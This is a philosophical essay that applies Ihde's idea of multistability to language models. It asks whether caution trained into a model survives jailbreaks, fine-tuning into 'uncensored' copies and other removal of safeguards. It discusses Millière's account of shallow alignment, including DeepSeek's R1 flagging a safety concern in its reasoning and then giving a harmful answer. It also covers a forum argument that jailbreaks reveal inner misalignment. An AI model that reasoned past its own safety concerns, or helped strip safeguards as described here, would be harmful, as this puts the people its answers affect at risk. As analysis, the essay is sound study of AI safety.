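# Multistability of technologies and the fragility of values built into AI models

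## How a language model is given values, and how others change them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that build these models train them to follow norms, such as declining to help with a crime or sending a worried person to a doctor. Other people can partly or completely undo that training and use the same model under different norms. Philosophers of technology were debating comparable cases long before language models existed. Don Ihde held that a technology has no single essence, because one artifact supports several stable uses and meanings, a thesis known as multistability. Language models are a hard test of this thesis because their designers try to build the limits of proper use into the model itself.

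Suppose a company trains a language model to be a cautious assistant and publishes it for anyone to download. If a user asks for the dose of a strong sedative, the assistant gives no figure and suggests asking a pharmacist. A hospital downloads the model and trains it further on its own records to turn doctors' dictation into tidy notes. The hospital's copy routinely writes down sedative doses because the notes contain them. Someone else downloads the original model, trains it never to refuse a request, and republishes it online under a new name as an "uncensored" model.

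Caution is the most obvious value that the company's published model might have had. The hospital relaxed it for good reasons and the stranger removed it, and both ended up with a model that still writes fluent, useful text. The stranger's success does not show that caution was never really part of the model, just as stealing a car's brakes does not show that the car never had any.

The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. In a survey of AI safety research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list medical note-taking among the jobs for which people adapt downloadable models. They also note that a downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so sensitive data need not go to another firm, which would matter to a hospital. The stranger has real counterparts too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe numerous models that people have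 fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

### From raw text to a cautious assistant

The company publishes mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass signals to one another. The weights set the strength of each connection between units and contain what the model has learned. Given some text *x* and weights *w*, the network computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, p(next | *x*, *w*). Software picks one, adds it to the end of *x* and runs the computation again, building the answer one piece at a time.

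The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer has the network predict each next piece of an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After the predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the pieces that actually came next. (Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log p(next | *x*, *w*) over the training text.) Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

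The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled manner of its own. Suppose someone types, "Write a letter that will scare my tenant into leaving before the lease is up." A base model may continue with a second landlord's complaint, since one such post often follows another on a forum. It may write the letter, threats included. If the text before the request reads like a legal advice column, it may well warn that such threats are illegal. All of these continuations are plausible because people have written all of these things.

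After safety training, the model responds to the same request far more consistently. It declines to write threats and offers to draft a lawful notice or explain how a landlord can negotiate an early end to a lease.

Developers carry out safety training in the second stage of development, post-training, using several methods together. They collect good sample answers and train the model to imitate them. They also have people rate the model's answers, then train it to make the kinds of answer that were rated highly more probable, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. And they attack their own model with inputs meant to draw out harmful answers, and train it to refuse such inputs. The ratings are a weak point because, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025, human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. The trained weights therefore only approximate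 the norms the company intended, and the company can find out how closely only by testing the model.

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the text before pretraining, so that the model learns much less of it. Refusal training instead teaches a model to withhold knowledge it may already have. The assistant that declines to frighten the tenant, for example, can still write a threatening letter for a character in a novel. This difference matters for the puzzle because the stranger removes restraint, which at least looks like a value. Ignorance is a poor candidate for one, since being unable to pick a lock doesn't make a person honest.

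### Prompt, weights and service

The model's reply depends on *x* and *w*. Someone who wants different behaviour can change either of them, or only the service through which people reach the model.

The prompt, *x*, consists of the user's message, the conversation so far, and any standing instructions that a company has placed ahead of it. The hospital could get part of what it wants by adding an instruction that the reader is a doctor and that notes should record doses exactly. This doesn't change the weights, and the effect lasts only while the instruction remains in the prompt. A jailbreak is also an input, one that makes a model act against its safety training without changing its weights. Developers have trouble preventing jailbreaks. According to their own figures, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, attackers who had ten tries got past the safeguards of major models released between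 April 2024 and July 2025 about half the time. But a jailbreak suspends a norm only in the conversation where it is used, so the next person to start a new one gets the usual cautious responses.

Changes to a model's weights persist in every later conversation with that copy. One way to change them is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. People who hold the weights can also edit them directly, by calculating which numbers to change instead of training on new examples. Safety training is itself a form of fine-tuning, which the developer carries out first. The hospital and the stranger are therefore using the same kind of tool as the company, and it can remove values as well as instill them.

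A model is usually part of a larger service, or system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Such a system may include a filter, often a separate program, that stops a harmful request before it reaches the model or a harmful reply before it reaches the user. The company running the system can also monitor how people use it, set terms of use and close the accounts of those who break them. Developers use these measures in addition to safety training so that one may catch what another misses.

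A refusal is thus weak evidence about the model. It may come from the weights, a standing instruction or a filter, and the user often cannot tell which. If the stranger's copy answers a question that the company's website refuses, some of the difference may come from a filter that was never in the file, so the stranger did not have to remove it.

### What each kind of user can reach

| User | Prompt | Weights | Surrounding service |
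|---|---|---|---|
| Chat customer | Writes messages, under the company's standing instructions | No access | The company runs it and can close the account |
| Paying fine-tuning customer | Writes messages and usually the standing instructions | Can order further training on the company's computers, within its rules, but never holds the file | The company runs it and can check both the training data and the result |
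| Someone who has downloaded the weights | Writes everything | Can fine-tune or edit them freely | Runs it alone; a filter exists only if this person installs one |

Fine-tuning customers can change a model's weights only in ways the company allows. By early 2025, Microsoft, which rents out models from several developers, was screening each customer's training data for hateful, violent and self-harm content and rejecting data that failed. Before the customer could use the finished model, Microsoft also held simulated conversations with it to check for harmful answers. The stranger's project would have trouble passing these checks, while the hospital's might pass, perhaps after an argument about what its records contain.

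OpenAI is reducing this kind of access. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being withdrawn, organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to order new training from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Google still offers fine-tuning for its closed models, as described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. In May 2026, Microsoft made one form of fine-tuning for GPT-5 generally available, though on a "gated" basis.

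Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. How far someone can change a model depends on how they access it as well as on the model itself. A customer who fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b through Microsoft uses its computers and must follow its rules, while someone with a private copy can fine-tune the same model without outside checks.

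Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions, such as the restrictions on use in Meta's licence for Llama. A developer cannot stop a stranger from making a copy that the licence forbids, because the developer cannot see what happens on someone else's computer.

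Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a real barrier to casual users, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. For the same reason, the publisher can't fix the copies people already have. A company that discovers a flaw in a closed model can correct the version that all its customers use, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only issue a better version and hope that people switch to it. In the invented case, if the company made its assistant more cautious a month after release, the stranger's copy would stay the same.

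### How far open models trail closed ones

The stranger's copy matters because, at the end of 2026, the best downloadable models are only months behind the ones companies keep to themselves. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high as each leading open-weight model on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

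These figures depend on the day of the count. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a stronger open model appears. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones also varies by skill. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements that the research institute Epoch AI keeps updating, reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period from January to May. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July, gives a range of 3 to 12 months across capabilities. The estimates use different tests,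 so they need not agree. By any of them, the best model whose refusals outsiders can remove today is roughly as capable as the best model a company was selling, behind its own filters and terms of use, within the past year.

### Where the values were

There are three competing answers to the puzzle. The first is that the model is an instrument that never had values, and the caution belonged to the company that wanted it and the users who kept it. The second is that the company built the model to promote caution when used properly, so the original had values by design and the stranger's copy has lost something. The third is that the model's values depend on its users and setting, so the assistant, the hospital's note-taker and the uncensored copy may each have different values, and none of the three shows what the model is really like any better than the others.

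## Ihde's thesis that one artifact has several stable uses

The idea that a model may have different values depending on who uses it owes much to Don Ihde, an American philosopher who taught at Stony Brook University in New York. Ihde came to technology from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes how things appear to people. Several earlier philosophers had written about technology as a single force. Martin Heidegger, for example, held that modern technology leads people to see all of nature as a stock of resources. Ihde thought this fitted heavy industry better than electronics, and he distrusted any single account of all technologies.

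Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, recommended varying an example in imagination to find out what cannot change. A triangle can change in size, orientation or color, but it cannot gain a fourth side and remain a triangle, so having three sides is part of its essence. Ihde kept this method but gave up the goal of finding an essence. He kept finding several patterns that each held together on their own, with no essence behind them. He called these patterns stabilities, and he called a thing with more than one of them multistable.

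### The cube, the sardine can and the bow

Ihde's first examples were drawings. *Experimental Phenomenology, Second Edition* teaches the phenomenological method through visual illusions and ambiguous figures. The best known is the Necker cube, an outline of a wire box made of twelve straight lines. Most people first see the box from slightly above, then, after staring for a while, see it from below. With patience, they can also see the lines as a cut gem or as a flat picture of a six-legged insect in a six-sided cell.

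The drawing stays the same when a viewer stops seeing the box and sees the insect instead. Ihde concluded that what people see depends on more than the drawing, and that no reading is more correct than the others. The lines still rule out some readings, such as a bicycle.

The book first came out in 1977, and its second edition, published in 2012, adds a section on technologies and material culture. Ihde had already extended his analysis from drawings to tools in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990). In the preface to its Brazilian edition, *Tecnologia e o Mundo da Vida*, he called it his most systematic work on how people relate to technology.

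In the most famous example, Australian gold prospectors in 1930s New Guinea left behind oval sardine cans, which New Guineans wore on their foreheads as the centrepieces of elaborate headdresses. Ihde explains that the cans fitted into an existing practice of fashion, in which ornaments marked a person's identity and status, much as they do in Europe. The same people took longer to adopt the rifle. They knew war well, but they saw the weapon's value only once it was clear that it worked at a distance, somewhat like a spear. On this account, an object gets a stable use by becoming part of something people already do.

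Clocks are a larger-scale example. Shortly after 1077, the Chinese court astrologer Su Sung built a great clock to follow the stars. The emperor needed to know the positions of the constellations throughout the night because affairs of state and the rota of his wives and concubines followed the astrological calendar. The clock stayed inside the palace, and the court later abandoned it. In Europe, clocks were public, and whole towns came to organize their days by them. When Jesuits brought clocks back to China in Galileo's time, and cheap European ones followed, the Chinese treated them largely as art objects. Ihde remarked that one could almost say China had received the artifact without the technology.

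In lectures at Peking University in 2006, Ihde added the example of archery. Every bow uses a tight string on a curved frame to send an arrow at a target, but archers have applied this principle in very different ways. The longbow suits someone standing on the ground and would be useless on horseback. Mounted archers used a bow they could handle in the saddle, but it would have given a foot soldier less speed and power. Chinese artillery archers used a third kind. Each bow suits a particular posture and way of fighting, so none is the standard bow of which the others are imperfect versions. Ihde said that archery was multistable in precisely the same sense as the drawings, a claim that has caused problems since.

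### Many uses, but not any use

Robert Rosenberger, a philosopher who has done much to develop Ihde's idea, uses a pen to illustrate both the "multi" and the "stability" in multistability. In *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (2024), he points out that a pen made for writing can also stab someone, and that its tube might serve for an emergency tracheotomy, though people dispute how well. But a pen can't do or mean just anything. It is thin, stiff and hollow, and these properties rule out far more uses than they allow.

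Rosenberger (2016), in *Husserl's Missing Multistability*, credits the idea of multistability with helping Ihde's school to avoid both determinism and instrumentalism. The "multi" opposes determinism, the view that a technology dictates what people do with it, which cannot explain the headdress well. The "stability" opposes instrumentalism, the view that a technology is merely a means to ends that people already have. Instrumentalism has trouble explaining the European clock, which helped people to be punctual but also made punctuality something worth caring about.

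Instrumentalism is closely related to the value-neutrality thesis, the view that only the uses and users of artifacts carry values, not the artifacts themselves. Ihde rejects the inference that a sardine can must be neutral because it is packaging for one group and finery for another. He argues that a technology apart from every context of use is an abstraction, since a technology is what it is only in some use. Even a machine in a museum shows what people once did with it. He calls the clock essentially ambiguous, "though not neutral".

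Ihde's own text therefore contradicts the view, sometimes attributed to him, that a language model is a blank tool. But his argument supports the opposing view, that values are built into the model, less than it may seem to. It shows that people never encounter a technology without some use and some values around it. A defender of neutrality could agree and add that all the values come from the surroundings. A different argument is needed to show that caution was in the company's published model and would be there even if the model were stored unused on a disk.

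### The designer fallacy

In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) attacked the belief that designers determine what people will do with a technology. The term "designer fallacy" recalls the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for the mistake of treating an author's intention as the meaning of a poem. The cannery did not intend to make jewellery, and in Ihde's telling, the makers of Indian prayer wheels did not foresee that Europeans would turn the device into a windmill for pumping water, grinding grain and sawing wood.

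These cases show that designers do not determine use, though design may still influence it. The cannery's intentions meant nothing to the people who wore its cans, but the shape and metal it chose presumably mattered, since the wearers had to work with them. A company commits the fallacy if it assumes that its published model will remain a cautious assistant wherever people use it, but not if it only tries to make caution more likely.

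A sardine can is also an easy case for Ihde, because its makers didn't try to stop people from wearing it. Artifacts whose makers foresaw a use and tried to prevent it are harder cases.

### The bench and its armrests

A public bench is good for sitting and, if it is long and flat, for sleeping. To stop people sleeping on benches, many cities add armrests or dividers that make lying down impossible but leave sitting as comfortable as before. Rosenberger calls this closing a stability and finds it throughout public space. Some bins have openings that admit rubbish but not the hand of a person looking for food or recyclables, and some sheltered corners have sprinklers or loudspeakers to drive people away.

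Rosenberger calls an artifact's prevailing use in a setting its dominant stability. He developed a method called variational cross-examination to find out why that use prevails. He compares variations, as Husserl did, but looks for what keeps one in place and the others out rather than for the essence they share. He examines the habits and postures that people bring to the artifact, the other things and institutions it is connected to, and the physical changes people have made to it.

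A commuter who has sat on benches all her life sees a seat and hardly notices the armrest. Someone with nowhere to live may see a bed, or a bed that somebody has spoiled. The commuter's use fits the bus timetable and breaks no rule, while laws against sleeping in public, enforced by cameras and officers, work against the sleeper. The armrest also gets in the sleeper's way, but a bench without armrests on a well-policed street might have no more sleepers than a bench with them, so the metal alone doesn't explain who uses the bench and how. Rosenberger adds that whenever one use dominates, we should ask for whom and over whom it dominates.

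The bench somewhat weakens Ihde's case against the designer fallacy. Designers can reliably remove uses, at least for people without the tools to alter the artifact, but they have less control over what people do with the remaining uses.

The same comparison works for the invented assistant of the previous section. Its customers habitually type a question and expect help. The company's filter, terms of use and power to close accounts correspond to the law around the bench, and safety training corresponds to the armrest. Rosenberger's question also applies, since a refusal to give the dose of a sedative stops the hospital's doctors along with the poisoner, just as an armrest inconveniences an old man who feels faint along with the rough sleeper.

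### What stays the same while the uses vary

An analyst who calls the seat and the bed two stabilities of one bench has to keep something fixed. Kyle Whyte, a philosopher who published a theory of multistability in 2015, called this the pivot, meaning whatever allows a variation to count as a variation. In Rosenberger's study of a glass bottle, the pivot is the bottle, which people can drink from, put flowers in, or break and use as a weapon. The pivot need not be an object. When the psychologist Jesper Aagaard studied laptops in classrooms, he kept the lesson fixed and compared how different uses of the laptop affected it. Whyte advised Ihde's followers to say which pivot they had chosen and why, especially if they hoped that the people they studied would learn something from the result.

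Ihde's own examples look less uniform in light of this advice. In the Necker cube the pivot is ink on paper, and with the sardine can it is the can. In archery it is only a principle, the tight string and the curved frame, because no single bow appears in all three cases. The cases in a further example have even less in common. Ihde compares Western navigators, who read their position from instruments and charts, with navigators of the South Pacific, who crossed thousands of kilometres of ocean without instruments. The Pacific navigators steered by the feel of the swell against the hull, the paths of stars, clouds that stood still over islands and birds flying home to roost. They spoke of the island as approaching the boat. The two groups shared no device, only the wish to reach land beyond the horizon, yet Ihde offers their systems as a parallel to the cube.

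The step from perception to technology is loose, and critics have good reason to object to it. The cube is remarkable because it stays the same while the viewer's experience changes completely, and because nobody can see it both ways at once. A longbow and an artillery bow, by contrast, are different objects, and an armoury can hold both. They are like a duck and a rabbit drawn on separate sheets, which no one would call an ambiguous picture. It is also unsurprising that a description as broad as "a string on a curved frame" fits several designs, just as the word "car" covers many kinds of car.

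The objection does not apply to the sardine can, which was the same piece of metal as packaging and as ornament, but it does show that Ihde used one word for at least two things. People can put an unchanged object to a new use, or they can alter an object, or build a new one on the same principle, to suit a new use. Philosophers writing about bottles and benches could usually ignore this distinction. For language models, it roughly separates jailbreaking, which leaves the model unchanged, from fine-tuning, which alters it.

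### Unchanged models and altered ones

A jailbreak leaves a model's weights unchanged, just as seeing the cube differently leaves the drawing unchanged. But a person who jailbreaks a model adds text, so a closer parallel would be someone who pencils shadows around the cube to make everybody see it from below.

Whether that person has changed the drawing depends on whether the shadows count as part of it, which is Whyte's question again. For language models, there is a good reason to leave the prompt out of the artifact. A model does nothing until it receives text, so if the text were part of the artifact, every message would create a new artifact, and no two people would ever have used the same model. If the weights are the pivot, a jailbreak, a standing instruction for doctors and an ordinary chat are all uses of one artifact.

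Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it belongs with the broken bottle and the bows. As with the bottle, someone alters a finished thing and keeps most of it, but here the original survives. When the stranger trains a downloaded copy never to refuse, the company's file and every other copy stay unchanged. There are then two models, as there are two bows, so it is slightly misleading to say that "the model" has lost its caution.

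If multistability covers only unchanged objects, the stranger's uncensored copy is a new artifact made from the company's model, not a use of that model. The copy doesn't show what the original was like in use, just as a broken bottle's sharp edges don't show that the bottle was dangerous to drink from. This restriction removes the most dramatic evidence for the claim that a model's values shift with its users. It also excludes Rosenberger's weapon and Ihde's archery, so followers of Ihde may be reluctant to accept it. Jailbreaks and other effects of changing the prompt would still count, but they show only that the original's caution was unreliable, not that it was absent.

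If altered objects instead count as stabilities of the original, its uses have hardly any limit, and the claim that they are "not unlimited" rules out almost nothing. A blacksmith with enough time can turn an iron bench into a gate, a plough or a set of saucepans, and someone with enough data and computing power can train any set of weights into nearly any other of the same size.

The thesis can still hold if it counts only alterations that take little work compared with making the new thing from scratch. Breaking a bottle takes a second, while grinding its glass into a lens takes a workshop. By that test, brief fine-tuning of a large model would count, but years of retraining on new material would not. Ihde proposed no such test, and adopting it would make multistability a matter of degree. The number of uses a model supports would also depend partly on the price of computing power that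 year.

Rosenberger reports another attempt to fit digital devices into the scheme, by the design scholar Heather Wiltse. She uses "multi-instability" to describe technologies that adapt to their users and become different objects as they do so. Her examples include voice systems that adjust to a person's way of speaking and algorithms that learn someone's preferences. A chat service that keeps notes on its customers fits this description well, but a downloaded set of weights doesn't, because ordinary conversation doesn't alter the file. The file changes only when someone modifies it, so in this respect it is more like a bench than a voice assistant.

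### Whether some stabilities are better than others

Commenting on a later book of Ihde's, the philosopher Yoni Van Den Eede asked whether some stabilities are better than others. In the drawings, none seems better, since the insect is as good a reading as the box. Ihde treated cultures the same way, describing Pacific and Western navigation as equally stable and successful. This was a useful corrective to people who measured every society by its machinery. But it is hard to regard all the uses of a bench as equally good, and harder still when an artifact can be used as a weapon.

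One use of an artifact can be better than another in several senses. It may be more secure, so that people fall into it easily and keep to it. The object may do that job well, as a pen is better at writing than at surgery. Or the use may be morally better, which the thesis doesn't address. Rosenberger concedes that Ihde's school has no ethical or political theory of its own and has to borrow one. He does so openly to condemn the bench, whereas Ihde was often wary of such criticism. Anyone who thinks the hospital's note-taker is a better use of the company's model than the stranger's copy therefore needs reasons from outside the thesis, such as what the doctors need and what the stranger's customers ask for.

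Van Den Eede also asked whether actual or potential stabilities deserve more emphasis. A historian of the bench can start with what people have done on benches, but the publisher of a language model has to think mainly about what people might do, because most of the uses lie in the future. The two approaches also need different evidence. Whyte distinguished variations that readers can check for themselves, such as the insect in the cube, from variations in a practice that an analyst may know only from outside. Anyone with the model can test whether a given prompt gets past its refusals, but finding out what people do with uncensored copies requires studying those people.

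### What limits a general-purpose model

A language model's limits are harder to see than a pen's. The model takes in and produces text, so it can't hold a door open, but text is part of so much of what people do that this limit rules out few uses. People can also connect the model's output to other software and machines, which adds more uses.

A language model could produce any sentence through a long enough run of improbable words, but nobody can make use of such luck. A stable use is better understood as one that people can count on, where a certain sort of request reliably gets a certain sort of answer. In this sense, a model's uses are limited. A model that has learned no Hungarian can't serve as a Hungarian translator, whatever the prompt. Developers who filter dangerous material out of the training text impose the same kind of limit, as a toolmaker does by choosing a softer metal.

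Other limits come from outside the model's weights. The philosopher Bas de Boer argues that one use of a technology dominates others because of the norms of the practice where people use it. For example, a doctor dictating notes doesn't ask the software for a poem, although nothing in the model prevents it.

Safety training leaves much of a model's ability intact but makes users less likely to succeed in putting it to certain uses, so it can reasonably be called an attempt to narrow the model's stabilities. It restricts use less firmly than a steel armrest on a bench, which stops everyone who tries to lie there until someone removes it. Safety training changes the probability of a refusal, which also depends on how the request is worded.

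When a company trains a model after pretraining, it gives the model a main use and also narrows the others. A base model has a great many possible uses but few that anyone could rely on, as the request about frightening a tenant showed. Training on good sample answers gives it a dominant stability, that of an assistant which replies to what people ask. Training it to refuse then closes some of the uses that an obedient assistant would otherwise have. A city does something similar when it buys a bench and then bolts armrests to it. The stranger who makes an uncensored copy wants to remove the refusals but keep the assistant, because the stranger's customers want something that answers questions and would have little use for a base model.

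## The case that removable values were never the model's own

There are two different arguments that the company's assistant never had any values. According to the value-neutrality thesis, only people can have values, so no model or other artifact could have them, however it behaved. According to the jailbreak argument, a machine might have values, but today's language models don't, because users can so easily get them to act against their training. If a company built a model that nobody could jailbreak, that would remove the evidence for the jailbreak argument but wouldn't affect the neutrality thesis.

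### Where Pitt looked for values

Explicit defences of the neutrality thesis are rare, as Heyndels (2023) notes. The clear exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt's "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), published in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited by Kroes and Verbeek. Pitt argues that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values".

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. On this account, someone who claims to value the end of poverty but does nothing about it doesn't really value it. Pitt recognizes that this definition risks assuming what he set out to prove, because if a value has to motivate its owner, artifacts lack values by definition. He therefore adds two arguments that rely less on the definition.

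The first concerns a well-known story about Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, Moses had the overpasses on a Long Island road built too low for buses, to keep poorer city residents away from the beaches. The story is disputed, but Pitt assumes for the sake of argument that it is true. He imagines looking at the engineers' drawing and asking someone to point to the value. The drawing has an arrow with a height written beside it and many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks the height as prejudice and the rest as engineering. Pitt can't find the value in the finished overpass either, only brick, stone and pavement.

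This challenge sets too strict a test, though it fits a language model even better than an overpass, because a model is almost entirely numbers. If someone printed out every weight in the company's assistant, no reader would find its caution on any page. Nobody can point to a wine glass's fragility either. People know about it from what happens when glasses fall. If a model's caution is likewise a way of responding to certain requests, a reader's failure to find it among the weights is little evidence that the model has no caution.

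Pitt's second argument, which he defends more seriously, is that so many values go into any artifact that saying it has them is uninformative. Designers, managers, buyers and salespeople all make choices, and every choice involves values. He asks whose value his university's football stadium would embody. The president may care about prestige, while the players may dream of professional careers.

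The same question applies to the company's assistant. A lawyer may have wanted it to refuse dangerous requests to avoid a lawsuit, a sales manager to sell it to schools, and a safety researcher to keep people from getting hurt. The workers who rated its answers may just have been following instructions. The model's caution therefore doesn't come from any one person, but it may not need to. A hospital's hygiene rules protect patients even though the people who write them also have mixed motives. People can likewise ask what a model's training promotes without first settling each employee's motives.

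Pitt also suspects that people talk about the values of machines to escape blame. He holds that if a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, the fault lies with an owner who neglected them or with whoever made or checked them badly. By the same reasoning, the stranger can't blame the uncensored copy for what it tells people. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the original had values, since people can also be responsible for the values they build into things.

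### The suitcase with no bomb in it

The neutrality thesis would have a serious weakness if it implied that the stranger's work made no moral difference. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, show how it can avoid this implication. They describe a strong neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. Their own weak neutrality thesis keeps the first two claims and drops the third.

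Peterson and Spahn's example is a terrorist who wants to kill ten million people with a small atomic bomb hidden in a suitcase. He presses the red button and the bomb goes off. In a second version, he presses it with the same intention, but the suitcase is empty and nothing happens. Anyone who gives consequences any moral weight has to evaluate the two acts differently, although the only difference between them is an artifact, the bomb. Peterson and Spahn even suggest that pressing the button of the empty suitcase might not be wrong, which many readers will find hard to accept. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, reads the case more cautiously: both acts are immoral, but only the explosion would give anyone grounds to demand reparations.

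The weak thesis accounts well for the uncensored copy. Suppose a man asks the company's assistant how much sedative would kill his wife, and it refuses. If the stranger's copy then answers the same question, the wife is in more danger and the stranger bears some blame. Peterson and Spahn can accept all of this without granting that the original had a value. They can say that its refusal reduced the danger of the man's request, as the absence of a bomb reduced the danger of pressing the button.

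Peterson and Spahn have a similar reply to people who infer values or intentions from a technology's influence. Ihde observed that a fountain pen slows writers down, which leaves them time to think about each sentence. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who builds on Ihde's work, concluded from this that writing technologies have a kind of intentionality. Peterson and Spahn answer that a path through an Alpine valley also steers people, and nobody thinks the path intends anything. Like technologies, a storm or a new volcanic island may open up new options. Tollon gives the example of the microwave oven, which made it easier to eat alone and led people to value doing so. The same reply applies, because something can change people's values without having any itself.

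These comparisons suit pens and ovens. They fit the assistant less well, because a path is the same for every walker, while the assistant helps with a lawful notice to a tenant and declines to write a threat. The two claims that the weak thesis retains also leave open whether artifacts can embody values. Someone can agree that a sea wall is not an agent and bears no responsibility, and still hold, as Ibo van de Poel does, that it embodies the value of safety because its builders designed it for safety. To rule that out, Peterson and Spahn would need a further premise that only agents can have values. Language models are a harder case for that premise than suitcases are, since they at least behave somewhat like agents. The jailbreak argument concerns whether they behave like agents that have values.

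### The jailbreak argument

The argument is common among people who work on AI safety. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Text alone can put any current language model into a mode in which it acts against the values its developer trained into it.
2. If an input can do this to a system, the system has not internalised those values.
3. So current language models have not internalised their values.

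To internalise a value, in this sense, is to hold it firmly enough to act on it under pressure as well as in ordinary conditions. According to this argument, models understand human values fairly well and usually act on them after safety training, but this default behaviour does not amount to a commitment. On this view, the stranger who made the uncensored copy removed only a habit, because the model had no deeper caution to remove.

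A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that ignorance can't explain why jailbroken models help with harmful requests. It considers only requests for help with obvious and serious harm. A model that has learned from much of the internet has plenty of evidence that people condemn such help, and models apparently recognise the harm even while jailbroken. No trainer rewarded them for giving this help, and their developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Yet people keep finding ways to get it, often by changing only the form of a request in ways that would not fool a person who understood the rule.

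The post concludes that models learned something narrower than the rule, and that it happened to match the rule on the training examples. A child might similarly learn not to take biscuits from the tin without learning not to take what belongs to others. The parents would notice the difference only when the child took biscuits that somebody had left on a plate.

The first premise generalises from the models people have tried to break. In the comments on the post, one person cited a theorem as proof that a suitable prompt could make almost any possible behaviour nearly certain, then withdrew that reading after going back to the paper. Another pointed out that defence isn't hopeless just because a harmful input exists, since every password lock opens with the right password.

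### Millière on shallow dispositions

The philosopher Raphaël Millière gives a fuller explanation of why jailbreaks succeed in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025). He says developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. A truthful answer to a chemistry question may help the person who asked but endanger someone else.

People also face conflicts between norms. Millière uses an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone can either keep a promise or prevent a serious accident, but not both. Ross held that both duties carry some weight, and that the person has to weigh them to work out what to do all things considered. In this case, preventing the accident outweighs keeping the promise. In Millière's view, preference training gives a model a separate tendency to follow each norm but no way of weighing one against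 another. When two tendencies conflict, the wording of the request determines which prevails. Many jailbreaks work by making the reasons to help seem strong or the risk of harm seem irrelevant.

Con artists exploit people in a similar way. A caller may tell an employee that he is a colleague locked out of his files shortly before a deadline. The employee wants to help colleagues but must also follow the security rules. If she is rushed, tired or upset, she may well give in. With time to think, she can ask what would happen if she refused, or whether she could help more safely. Millière takes this to show that deliberation is what protects people, and he cites security training as a way to strengthen it.

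He calls safety training shallow for two reasons. It makes a model's harmful abilities harder to reach with ordinary requests but does not remove them, so a small amount of further training can bring them back. It also teaches responses to particular kinds of request. A model that has learned to refuse questions about building bombs will probably refuse similar ones about missiles, but it may miss the same danger in an unfamiliar setting. Developers then train it against each new attack only after they discover it.

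Millière tested whether a model does better if it reasons in writing before it answers, using R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave a harmful answer anyway. At other times it refused, but only after setting out the dangerous material in its reasoning, where the user could read it. Millière holds that real deliberation has to detect a conflict, judge how much each norm matters in the case, settle the conflict on principle and then control what the model does. R1 fell short most clearly on the last requirement, because its reasoning had so little effect on its answers.

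Millière does not rule out that machines could do this. He sees promise in deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI uses to train models to reason about its written safety rules before they reply. He bases his claim that people are more resilient on psychological research and on how unlikely it seems that a person would fall for the same tricks, not on a test of both people and models.

His conclusion is also weaker than the neutrality side needs. He defines alignment by behaviour to avoid the question of whether a model has moral values. Shallow training shows that caution was never the model's own only if nobody can hold a value without being able to weigh it against others. That is a demanding standard for people. A man who returns every lost wallet out of habit, and couldn't say when an exception might be right, still seems honest. Millière himself compares trained models to people who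 follow moral rules of thumb, and few would say that such people have no values.

### People who would also fail the test

The second premise of the jailbreak argument looks doubtful when applied to people. The employee who lets the false colleague in may care a great deal about security. A commenter on the forum post makes this point with *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him that the attack is a simulation. His act shows that he was deceived, but it is weak evidence about his values.

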